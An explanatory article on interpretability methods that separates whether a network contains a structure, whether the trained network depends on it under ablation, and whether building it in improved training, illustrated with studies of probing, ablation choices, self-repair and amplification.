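# When Interpretable Internal Structure Does Not Improve a Neural Network's Task Performance

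## What it means for structure to be present without improving performance

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network that solves puzzles with two coupled modules, one updating slowly and one quickly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a "flat" recurrent transformer, which is the same size but repeatedly refines a single internal state, does about as well on hard Sudoku. Yet the HRM's two modules do separable work, since interfering with the slow one partway through a puzzle damages the answer far more than interfering with the fast one.

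Researchers sometimes build a component into a network to organise its computation, and inspection shows that organisation, sometimes very clearly, yet the network scores no better than a plainer one. Such results come up often enough in machine learning to need careful interpretation. They usually don't imply that the component has no function or that the inspection was wrong. Three different measurements are involved, and people describe all three with the same few phrases ("the model uses it", "it matters", "we removed it").

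### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and passes the results on. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network for a particular input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or the cells of a Sudoku grid) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Layers add to this stream and do not overwrite it. Part of what they add comes from attention heads: for each token, a head works out how much weight to give to the other tokens, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from those places. The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron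 (MLP), a block that transforms each token's numbers separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, one layer amounts to

new stream = old stream + attention(old stream) + MLP(old stream + attention(old stream))

with a rescaling step left out for simplicity. Stacking the layers gives one long sum, the input plus every contribution so far, which is why surgery on a transformer is practical: a researcher can delete or rescale a single term. The terms are not independent, though. A later head computes its contribution from whatever sum it receives, so deleting an early term changes the later ones as well.

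A component here is any part that a researcher can single out and alter in this way. It may be an attention head, a whole module, one of the HRM's two states, or a gate (a learned number that sets how much of a signal gets through).

### Reading activations and altering them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the property is decodable. But a flexible enough probe can learn to compute the property itself, so its success may show little about the network. Barez and colleagues describe the standard check, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. This check can miss large differences that other measures detect. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant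 Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case from Voita and Titov in which probes scored 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. The gap in accuracy was small, but encoding the real labels with the probe's help took 85 kilobits, while encoding the random ones took 470.

Probes need a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which it builds up during its own training. The usual training objective penalises two things at once, the error in rebuilding the activation and the total strength of the active features:

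‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, z is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets the balance between the two terms of the loss. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it. They study features instead of single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret.

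Ablation, unlike either of these tools, changes the network's behaviour. The researcher replaces the output of one component in a trained network with zeros or another uninformative value, such as an average, and measures how much worse the answers get. Amplification instead multiplies the component's output by a factor above 1. Steering is similar, but it adds a direction that the researcher has chosen, whereas amplification rescales whatever the component computed for that input. Ablations of directions or features need a control in which the researcher ablates an equal number of randomly chosen ones, because almost any damage to a network makes its performance somewhat worse.

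Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher records one activation while the model processes the first prompt and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the second. If the answer moves towards Paris, the activation carried information about the landmark or its city, and later layers used it. If the answer doesn't change, the information may be elsewhere, or in several places at once.

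### Presence, dependence and training benefit

Is the structure there at all? Probes and SAEs bear on that. Does the trained model depend on it? And did building it in make the model better than it would otherwise have been? Write A for accuracy on a fixed test set. The last two questions then have numerical answers:

D = A(with) − A(with, component removed)

B = A(with) − A(baseline)

Dependence (D) is the accuracy that a trained model loses when a component is ablated, with no further training. Training benefit (B) compares the model with another fully trained network that never had the component and is matched as closely as possible in parameters, data and computation.

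"Removing the component" can mean leaving it out before training, which measures B, or ablating it after training, which measures D, and this ambiguity causes much confusion. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the HRM's slow module before training, doubled the layers of the fast module to make up for the lost size, and saw similar performance. This can sound like an ablation with no effect, but it measures B and is compatible with any value of D.

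Amplification extends D into a curve. Let A(α) be the model's accuracy when we multiply the component's output by α. The component has its trained strength at α = 1 and no output at α = 0, so D = A(1) − A(0) whenever removal means setting the output to zero. Values of α above 1 show whether the trained model would do better or worse with more of the same signal. The curve does not show B, because every point on it uses the same weights and the baseline has different ones.

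Suppose a network with some component scores 80, and ablating the component lowers the score to 61. A baseline that never had the component also scores 80. Then D = 80 − 61 = 19 and B = 80 − 80 = 0, so the network depends heavily on the component even though it scores no higher than the baseline.

D can exceed B because the baseline learned another way to reach the same answers. Subtracting the definition of B from that of D gives D − B = A(baseline) − A(with, component removed), which in the example is 80 − 61 = 19. Neither network in that subtraction has a working component, so the 19-point gap comes from their training. The baseline developed its substitute for the component while it was being trained. The ablated network's remaining weights were trained around the component's output, so after the ablation its later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Nothing in training pushed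 this network to develop a substitute, and it is not retrained after the ablation.

Neuroscientists have seen something similar. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted song at once, while birds with permanent damage to the same region lost their song only temporarily. The parallel is loose, because a recovered bird is more like a network retrained after losing a part than a baseline that never had it. But in both cases, the size of the immediate damage is a poor guide to what the system could have done without the part.

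A measured B of 0 also calls for some caution, because a test set is finite. If the two scores of 80% in the invented example each came from 500 separate puzzles, each score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.5. A true benefit of 4 points in either direction would then be compatible with a measured B of 0. Scores vary further with the random starting point used in training, and a single pair of runs cannot show by how much.

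Presence, D and B can combine in more ways than one might expect:

| Structure present? | D | B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | large | positive | The model uses the component and is better for having it. |
| Yes | large | near zero | The model uses the component; the baseline does as well by another route. |
| Yes | large | negative | The model relies on a part that left it worse than the baseline. |
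| Yes | near zero | positive | The component helped during training; the finished model can do without it. |
| Yes | near zero | near zero | The structure is readable but idle, or a backup covers for its loss. |
| Yes | near zero | negative | The component cost accuracy in training and now does nothing measurable. |
| No | large | any | The component does something, but not what its designers had in mind, or the probe missed it. |
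| No | near zero | any | Any gain or loss came from elsewhere, such as extra parameters. |

A dissociation is a case in which two of the three measurements disagree, as they do in most of these rows. The rows with D near zero are the least certain because, as Barez and colleagues warn, unchanged performance after a removal does not show that the information was unused. The network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another pathway.

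A researcher may find a structure in a network, such as a record of which Sudoku rules the current grid violates, but then remove something larger or smaller than that structure. D applies only to what was removed. Rodrigues and Kang found rule violations easy to decode from the HRM's states. Erasing a whole state seriously hurt performance, but removing only the directions found by their probes had about the same effect as removing random ones. A large D for a module therefore does not imply a large D for every structure that can be decoded from it.

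### Where the distinction came from

The argument that a network can contain information without using it developed around 2020 as a criticism of probing. Researchers had spent several years showing that they could decode grammatical properties from language models, and readers often took this as evidence of how the models worked.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the inference directly. Their subject was BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and then deleted the direction it relied on. For a probe direction w and an activation h, the deletion is

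h − (h·w / w·w) w

which leaves h with no component along w. One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property again in the directions that remain. So they repeated the process until a fresh probe did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they fed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control they deleted equally many random directions.

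Coarse part-of-speech categories (noun, verb and so on) were decodable with 92% accuracy. Removing them took 264 directions and cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for the random control. D is therefore about 32 points, most of it specific to the property. The beginnings of phrases were also decodable, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for constant guessing, but removing them changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%, so D is slightly below zero. Across the study's six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for prediction was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to establish much.

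The figures for phrases come only from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase beginnings lowered performance by 0.8 points and removing phrase endings lowered it by 1.5, both somewhat more than the random control. These are still very small losses for information that can be read so easily from the network. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledged that BERT might have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only carried traces of them forward to the last one, so their result is evidence about the last layer only.

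In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network encodes a property that cannot help with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large existing dataset, they kept only the pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model tell the three answers apart. A probe still read tense from one of the models with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for a model of the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample.

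Much of that information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made numerical representations of words that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. Their cleanest test used strings of letters instead of language. Models had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, while the letter *c* appeared at random in half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less information about *c* and did the task equally well, which suggests that irrelevant information survives partly because models have spare capacity.

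Both papers concern the step from showing that a structure is present in a network to showing that the network depends on it. Hu and colleagues, who cite them together, add a further step, from knowing that a component affects behaviour to knowing what operation it performs. None of their five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms addresses whether a network trained without the component would have done just as well. That comparison usually appears in the benchmark table at the end of an architecture paper, and it requires at least one more training run.

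## What ablation shows and where it misleads

Ablation is appealing largely because it doesn't require a second training run. But researchers can disable a part of the network in several ways, and the result can depend heavily on which one they choose.

### Choosing what to put in the component's place

The researcher first decides how much to remove. A whole attention layer, one head in that layer and one direction in that head's output have different values of D. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's states and probe directions, discussed earlier, are an example.

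The later layers still need numbers from the missing part, so the researcher has to supply some. Zero ablation supplies zeros. Mean ablation supplies the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation supplies the output that the component produced on some other randomly chosen input, and researchers usually average over several such draws. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose a fourth option, the constant that does the least damage:

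a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output when the component always returns a, L is a loss that grows as the two outputs differ, and E is the average over inputs. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. Their loss compares the ablated model with the intact model rather than with the correct answers, so it is similar to D but would count an ablation that fixed a mistake as damage.

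An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A network sorts letters into three trays, with 20% belonging in tray A, 30% in B and 50% in C. One component identifies the correct tray and outputs 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. The later layers send a letter to A if this output is below 1.5, to B if it is between 1.5 and 3, and to C if it is above 3. The intact network makes no mistakes.

| Replacement | Value supplied | Result | Accuracy | D |
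|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Every letter goes to A | 20% | 80 |
| Mean | 2.8 | Every letter goes to B | 30% | 70 |
| Resampled | 1, 2 or 4, in the usual proportions | Letters go to random trays | 38% | 62 |
| Optimal | Any number above 3 | Every letter goes to C | 50% | 50 |

All four replacements remove the same information. Without it, the network can do no better than guess the most common tray, which is right half the time, so 50 points of D reflect lost information. Zero ablation adds another 30 points because the later layers treat 0 as "tray A". The mean, 2.8, isn't neutral either, because the later layers treat it as a B even though no letter ever produces that value.

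Li and Janson call the first kind of damage "deletion" and the second "spoofing". Spoofing can also happen when the replacement conflicts with what the rest of the network has computed about the input, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum, because any replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do better on average than the best constant in it.

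In a real model, the measured damage depends heavily on the ablation method. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component is spoofing. The choice of method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful procedure, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

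No simple replacement is always the worst. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses ordinary ablation by keeping a small set of connections, called a circuit, and replacing everything outside it. Researchers score such a circuit by how closely its outputs match the full model's. Geng and colleagues built pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the higher score went to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. On a task about comparing years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampled activations and 53.4% with zeros. On the task with Mary and John, they also paired the published circuit with altered versions of it, and the worse circuit got the higher score in 33.9% of those pairs with means and 3.9% with zeros. They used resampling to judge which circuit was better, which probably makes resampling look more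 reliable in this comparison than it is.

### Controls and error bars

A random control removes an equal number of randomly chosen parts, but it is not always obvious whether to match the total number or the number in each layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) includes an extreme case, a group of 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. Mean-ablating the group destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study, which concerns how the model handles a repeated block of random tokens. A random set of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%. A random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the group destroyed 90.5%.

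The second control is weaker evidence than it seems, because 222 of its 443 heads belonged to the original group. That group contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no separate set can have the same number of heads in every layer. The first control avoids this overlap, but its heads are in different layers, which might explain some of the contrast.

Test items add another source of error, though a smaller one than in a comparison of two separate samples. The intact and the ablated network answer the same puzzles, so only the puzzles on which they differ affect D. If the ablation turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right, out of n puzzles, then

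D = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 500 puzzles, b = 30 and c = 10, D is 4 points with a standard error of about 1.25 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the two scores (say 80% and 76%) as independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 points and the interval would include zero. Geng and colleagues get the same advantage by randomly resampling their prompts and keeping each prompt's measurements together. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs.

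The effects of separate ablations also don't add up to the effect of ablating the parts together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports, for four of its models, the effects of ablating five heads in a group, the rest of the group, and the whole group. The first two effects summed to well over the third. This is expected when parts work in sequence, because removing any one of them disrupts the whole sequence. The sum can instead be too low when one part can compensate for the loss of another.

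### When later layers make up the difference

Researchers had noticed "backup" heads in GPT-2-small by 2022. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the phenomenon across a whole 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

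McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is the raw score the model gives that word before turning scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, and they computed it by putting that output alone through the model's final scoring step. The total effect is how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer and let all later layers respond. They ablated the layer by replacing its activations with ones resampled from 15 other prompts.

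For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late MLP layers, which lower the preferred word's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance.

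If a layer adds 10 to a logit and later layers make up 70% of the drop when it is removed, the ablation lowers the logit by only 3. Accuracy can understate the layer's role even more, since it doesn't change unless another word overtakes the preferred one. Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random units. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout.

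Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing, though less consistently, when they studied single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. Later components restored only part of a head's direct effect, the amount varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the correction overshot. One of the two mechanisms they describe can hardly be called repair, because it comes from the final normalisation step. That step divides the residual stream by its size, so if deleting a head makes the stream smaller, everything else in it becomes proportionally larger.

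More recent work questions whether much repair occurs. Suppose a head adds 10 to the right word's logit and a later MLP subtracts 70% of whatever the head supplies. Deleting the head removes both the 10 and the 7 subtracted from it, so the logit falls by 3. In a second network, the MLP normally does nothing but adds 7 when the head's output is missing, so the logit again falls by 3. The ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution in the first network, which is 3, but understates it in the second, where it is 10. Telling the two apart requires looking at the MLP in the intact network, where it subtracts 7 in the first case and does nothing in the second.

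Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the first picture. They describe a later unit's response as a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose of the intervention, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is a slope that stays the same whether or not anyone ablates anything. In four models from different families, 68 of 81 later directions followed this law. All of that evidence comes from a single task about judging factual claims, so it may not cover every case that researchers have called self-repair.

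*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supplies some evidence for each picture. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from a small Pythia model one after another. By the tenth removal, other heads that normally suppress copying had almost stopped doing so, much as a fixed counterweight would. But the researchers also found backup heads whose contribution grew after a full ablation. When they cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The loss of direct input alone therefore doesn't trigger the backup response.

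The dispute matters less for D than it may seem, because both sides agree that accuracy fell after the ablation. They disagree about what the component contributed before the ablation, which D does not measure.

### Removing a part and never having had it

Self-repair makes D small, but *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) describes a case in which D is large and greatly overstates what a component adds to a design. Tian also cites earlier cases in which removal and retraining disagreed. In one of them, Liu et al. (2019) found that small architectures trained from scratch could match networks pruned from larger ones and then fine-tuned.

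Tian's networks label each of 4,096 positions along a stretch of chromosome with one of two ancestral populations. The networks are convolutional, so each layer uses only a fixed window around a position. The first block of layers covers a window of 9 positions. Eight more blocks, with increasingly wide gaps between the positions they use, widen the window to 2,049. Tian asked what these eight long-range blocks contribute.

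The complication comes from normalisation layers, which keep activations in a convenient range. For the activation x at position t, such a layer computes

z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. If the layer takes μ and σ over the whole sequence, every position receives some information about all the others, and none of it passes through a convolution. Tests that vary one position at a time would miss this, because a distant position has only about 0.003% of the influence that a position has on itself. Together these influences are large, though. Adding the same amount to every position raises the mean by that amount and leaves z unchanged, so the tiny influences of all the positions through μ and σ must exactly cancel the direct influence of x.

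A summary of the whole sequence is very useful for this task because ancestry comes in long runs. Most of Tian's simulated sequences had a single label throughout, so a network that could tell which population dominated could get nearly all the labels right.

Tian deleted the eight blocks from trained networks to get D, and trained networks that never had them to get B. These are the results at one level of difficulty, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs:

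| Normalisation | D | B | D ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch (fixed constants after training) | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Whole sequence, each channel separately | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Whole sequence, channels in groups | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

D is between 41 and 47 points in every row, while B drops from about 37 with one kind of normalisation to about 4 with another. The baselines are smaller than the full networks because Tian didn't replace the missing parameters, but the reduction in size is the same with both kinds of normalisation, so it can't explain the difference in B.

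For the last row, the full network's accuracy is 96.1% and the baseline's is 91.6%. Subtracting D leaves the ablated network at about 55%. With separate normalisation at each position, it is at about 51%. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so D had little room to differ between them.

Tian's explanation is that each block contains its own normalisation layers, so deleting the blocks also removes part of the path that carries the summary. The remaining weights were trained with the full path and can't pass the summary through the layers that are left. A new network trained without the blocks learns to do this. The networks in the first three rows have no such path after training, and their two measurements nearly agree.

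Averaged over five levels of difficulty, D was 8.3 times B. On real human chromosomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, it was 16.1 times B, but that ratio is 29.2 points divided by only 1.8, and the 1.8 varied by about a point between runs. The difference between D and B should therefore be described no more precisely than as an order of magnitude. Tian says that ablation "overstates" the blocks' contribution, which is right if contribution means B. Ablation does measure D correctly, because these trained networks fall almost to chance without the blocks.

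Ablation and retraining can even show different trends. In a milder test, Tian removed only the blocks with wider gaps and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. With ablation, the remaining share fell from 79% on the easiest version of the task to 28% on the hardest, which would suggest that harder problems rely more on these long-range blocks. With retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

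The effect occurs under narrow conditions. It fades as labels switch more often and is nearly gone at ten switches per sequence. Tian checked the code of thirteen published models for similar tasks and found this kind of normalisation in two. The underlying problem is more general because a block, head or module often does something besides what its designers intended, and deleting it removes both functions. For sequence models, Tian recommends one extra training run in which normalisation does not span the sequence. If the component's apparent importance changes, the ablation was also measuring the effect of normalisation.

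### A gain that survives the part's removal

The opposite dissociation, with D near zero and B large, appears in an appendix to *Don't Read Everything* (2026). In that paper, Le, Nguyen and colleagues study linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. It stores earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix S and reads from S by multiplying it by a query, a vector computed from the current token. The stored items interfere with each other, so these models have trouble retrieving a particular item from a long text.

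Le and colleagues correct the query before it reads the memory:

corrected q = q − λΣq

Each stored item has a key, the vector a query must match to retrieve it. Σ is the covariance of the keys stored so far, and λ is a gate between 0 and 1. The correction shrinks the query along the directions in which keys vary most. An unusual item tends to lie outside those directions, so it should stand out more.

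They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same 40 billion tokens, one with the correction and one without. The model without it, which they call the backbone, is the baseline. The two scored similarly on most tests. Average accuracy on seven common-sense tasks, for example, was 56.2% with the correction and 55.6% without. The exception was finding a long random identifier in a text of about 4,000 tokens, where the corrected model scored 46.6% and the backbone 6.0%, so B is 40.6 points on that test.

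Switching the correction off in the trained model changed accuracy at finding a hidden pass-key by at most 2.2 points, in texts from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. This is weak evidence about B, because the backbone already scored 100% at 4,000 tokens, so there was no gain for the ablation to remove. Accuracy at finding numbers and identifiers changed by at most 1.6 points. This result is more informative, because the model without its correction still scored at least 45.0% where the backbone scored 6.0%.

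The gate started training at about 0.01, then rose to an average of 0.29 on ordinary text and 0.40 at the points where the model has to retrieve something. Those values alone could easily have led a researcher to a different conclusion, that the finished model relies on the correction for retrieval.

One reading is that the component matters only during training. Perhaps sharper reads from memory led the other weights to store items in a form that is easier to retrieve, and by the end of training that form no longer needed the sharper reads. McGrath and colleagues similarly conjectured that the redundancy behind self-repair may be useless in a finished model but may help during training, if updates occasionally break a part. If this reading is right, engineers could train with the query correction and then delete it, because it slows text generation by about 35% and enlarges the model's running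 memory by half.

The improvement may have other explanations, and Le and colleagues say that switching the correction off does not identify the cause. Chance is an obvious possibility, because they report no repeated training runs. The backbone's 6.0% also looks odd, given that a 500-million-parameter backbone of the same design scored 30.2% on the same test. Two other variants of the correction, each trained separately at the larger size, scored 55.6% and 20.0%. All three corrected models did better than the backbone, which is some evidence against pure luck, but their scores vary too widely for 40.6 points to be a good estimate of the benefit.

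Some of the gain could also come from a scaling step that the switch would leave in place. The corrected models scale every query and key to length 1, and Le and colleagues mention this only for those models, so the backbone may lack it.

The correction may also be weak in the finished model. Because keys have length 1, their variances along the 256 directions of a head sum to at most 1. Even with the gate at 0.40, the query therefore shrinks by less than 0.2% along an average direction. It shrinks noticeably only along directions where the variance is concentrated. That would help explain the small D, but not the large B. Repeated runs of both models would settle whether the benefit is real, and switching the correction off partway through training would show when the model stops depending on it.

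### What a null result and a large effect license

A D near zero, with a narrow interval, supports the claim that swapping this component for this replacement in this trained network reduces performance little on inputs like these. The component may still have contributed in the intact network, since a backup component can take over its role after ablation. A researcher who suspects this can measure the component's direct effect in the intact network, or ablate the component and the suspected backup together.

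A large D shows that this network's later layers depend on something from the ablated location. A badly chosen replacement is an unlikely explanation if D stays large under optimal ablation, and general fragility is unlikely if D is much larger than in the random control. But D was almost the same in Tian's networks whether including the long-range blocks in the design improved performance by 4 points or 37.

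A component can improve a network by more than the network loses without it, so D is not always an upper bound on B. The previous section's identity, D − B = A(baseline) − A(with, component removed), shows that B is no greater than D exactly when the baseline is at least as accurate as the ablated network. This seems likely, because the baseline had a whole training run to adjust to the component's absence, and it is true in all five rows of Tian's table. But it fails for the query correction on long identifiers, where the baseline scored 6.0% and the ablated network scored at least 45.0%. A null ablation therefore can't rule out a training benefit until someone has trained the baseline, and then they can measure B directly.

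## What amplification shows and where it misleads

Ablation measures A(α) at α = 0. Amplification measures it at α > 1, and researchers use it to test whether a network fails because a mechanism that does the right thing has an output too weak to change the answer. If so, multiplying that output should improve accuracy. If accuracy stays flat as the multiplier grows, weakness was probably not the problem. Researchers use similar reasoning when they force a learned gate fully open or steer a medical model's features for clinical hazards.

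### Rising, flat, peaked and collapsing curves

For a single puzzle, let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. If the component had a purely linear effect, then

m(α) = r + αc

where c is the component's contribution at its trained strength and r is the contribution of everything else. The network is right when m is above zero. With r = −3 and c = 2, it is wrong at α = 1 but right at any α above 1.5. With c = 0.1 it would need a multiplier above 30, and with a negative c more amplification only makes things worse.

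Accuracy averages over many such puzzles, each with its own r and c. Suppose that out of 100 puzzles, the network answers 60 correctly at every strength, 20 only above α = 1.5, and 20 only up to α = 3. Accuracy is then 80% at α = 1, 100% at α = 2 and 80% again at α = 4, so a researcher who compared only α = 1 and α = 4 would conclude that amplification doesn't change accuracy.

| Shape above α = 1 | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
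|---|---|---|
| Rising | The component helps, and its trained strength is too low for these inputs. | The extra signal favours an answer that happens to be common in the test. |
| Flat | The component contributes little to these answers. | Margins moved without crossing zero, gains and losses cancelled, or normalisation removed the multiplier. |
| Peaked | A somewhat stronger signal helps until its side effects take over. | The researcher picked the best of many multipliers on the test items. |
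| Collapsing | The component favours wrong answers, or its strength was already about right. | Later layers receive values that never occurred in training. |

Amplification is unlikely to help a fully trained model much, because multiplying an attention head's output by α has the same effect as multiplying the head's output weights by α, which training could already have done. If training has reached a minimum of its loss, a slightly larger α can't improve the average loss on the training data. Any gain has to come from inputs that differ from the average, and the same change may worsen performance on other inputs.

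### Normalisation and unfamiliar activations

Later layers read the residual stream through normalisation steps, which rescale it to a standard size. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the component adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After normalisation to length 1, the two parts have lengths

component: α / √(100 + α²)  rest: 10 / √(100 + α²)

At α = 1 these are about 0.10 and 1.00. At α = 16 they are 0.85 and 0.53, so the component's part has grown 8.5 times and everything else has lost nearly half its strength. Beyond that, the component's part can't grow much more, while the rest keeps shrinking. The curve can therefore flatten, or collapse as other information disappears, even if the component computes the right thing. Some networks also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, and multiplying the output before that step has no effect.

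The letter-sorting network from the discussion of ablation shows how unfamiliar activations cause accuracy to collapse. Its component outputs 1, 2 or 4 for trays A, B and C, and the later layers use cut-offs of 1.5 and 3. Accuracy is 100% for any α between 0.75 and 1.5. Just above 1.5, letters for A go to tray B and letters for B go to tray C, so accuracy falls to 50% and stays there. The component still identifies every letter correctly, but the later layers' cut-offs only work when its outputs are close to their original size.

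Later layers can also hide a gain by cancelling a fixed share of the component's output, as in Ahmad and colleagues' account of self-repair.

A convincing amplification experiment therefore needs to test several multipliers and measure margins as well as accuracy. It also needs a random control, because amplifying almost anything can shift answers that were nearly tied.

### An immature head that extra strength does not fix

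Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used amplification to test whether a head early in training is a weak version of the same head at the end. They studied Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. The task is again the one with Mary and John. The sentences end in "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is Mary, the name that appears once. They compared only the logits of the two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

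Early in training, accuracy falls well below chance. The 160M model reaches its lowest point, 31.7%, at step 2,000 of 143,000, although it is still getting better at predicting text in general. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below chance, with an average low of 27.7%. At this stage the 160M model's top prediction is almost never either name, so its errors mostly consist of giving the wrong name a higher probability than the right one when both are unlikely.

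One cause is a set of 21 heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference between the right and wrong names rose by 0.80. D, measured in logits, is negative for these heads because the model does better without them. In a separate comparison, the same replacement raised the difference by 1.09, while replacing 200 control sets of similar heads changed it by between −0.02 and 0.06. In another 160M model that they trained separately, the gain was 0.319, almost the same as the best control's 0.316.

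They also found a direction in the activations from which a probe could decode whether a name had appeared before. Accuracy fell steadily from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted more of this direction, while subtracting random directions had almost no effect. If the direction had caused the wrong preference, subtracting it should have raised accuracy.

In the finished 160M model, one head lowers the repeated name's logit. It gives 93.4% of its attention to the name's second mention, and its direct effect on the name's logit is −6.22. At the low point, the same head gives that mention 0.9% of its attention and has a direct effect of −0.034. The head may already work the same way at that point, but too weakly to have much effect.

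Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the head's output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to −0.744, −0.720, −0.655 and −0.535, respectively. Accuracy at the largest factor was 36.3%. In a second experiment, they did not scale the output but replaced the head's weights with those from the end of training. They left the rest of the early model unchanged, and it supplied the head's inputs.

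| Model | Accuracy at the low point | Output × 16 | Mature weights for one head | Share of logit gap closed | Share closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 31.7% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | 29.3% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1B | 36.3% | not reported | 81.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The gap is the change in logit difference from the low point to the end of training. The last column is the control, in which eight randomly chosen heads received their mature weights. The contrast is more impressive because the control received eight times as many new parameters. But the random selection excluded the twenty heads that most favour the correct name, so the control probably understates the effect of a random group.

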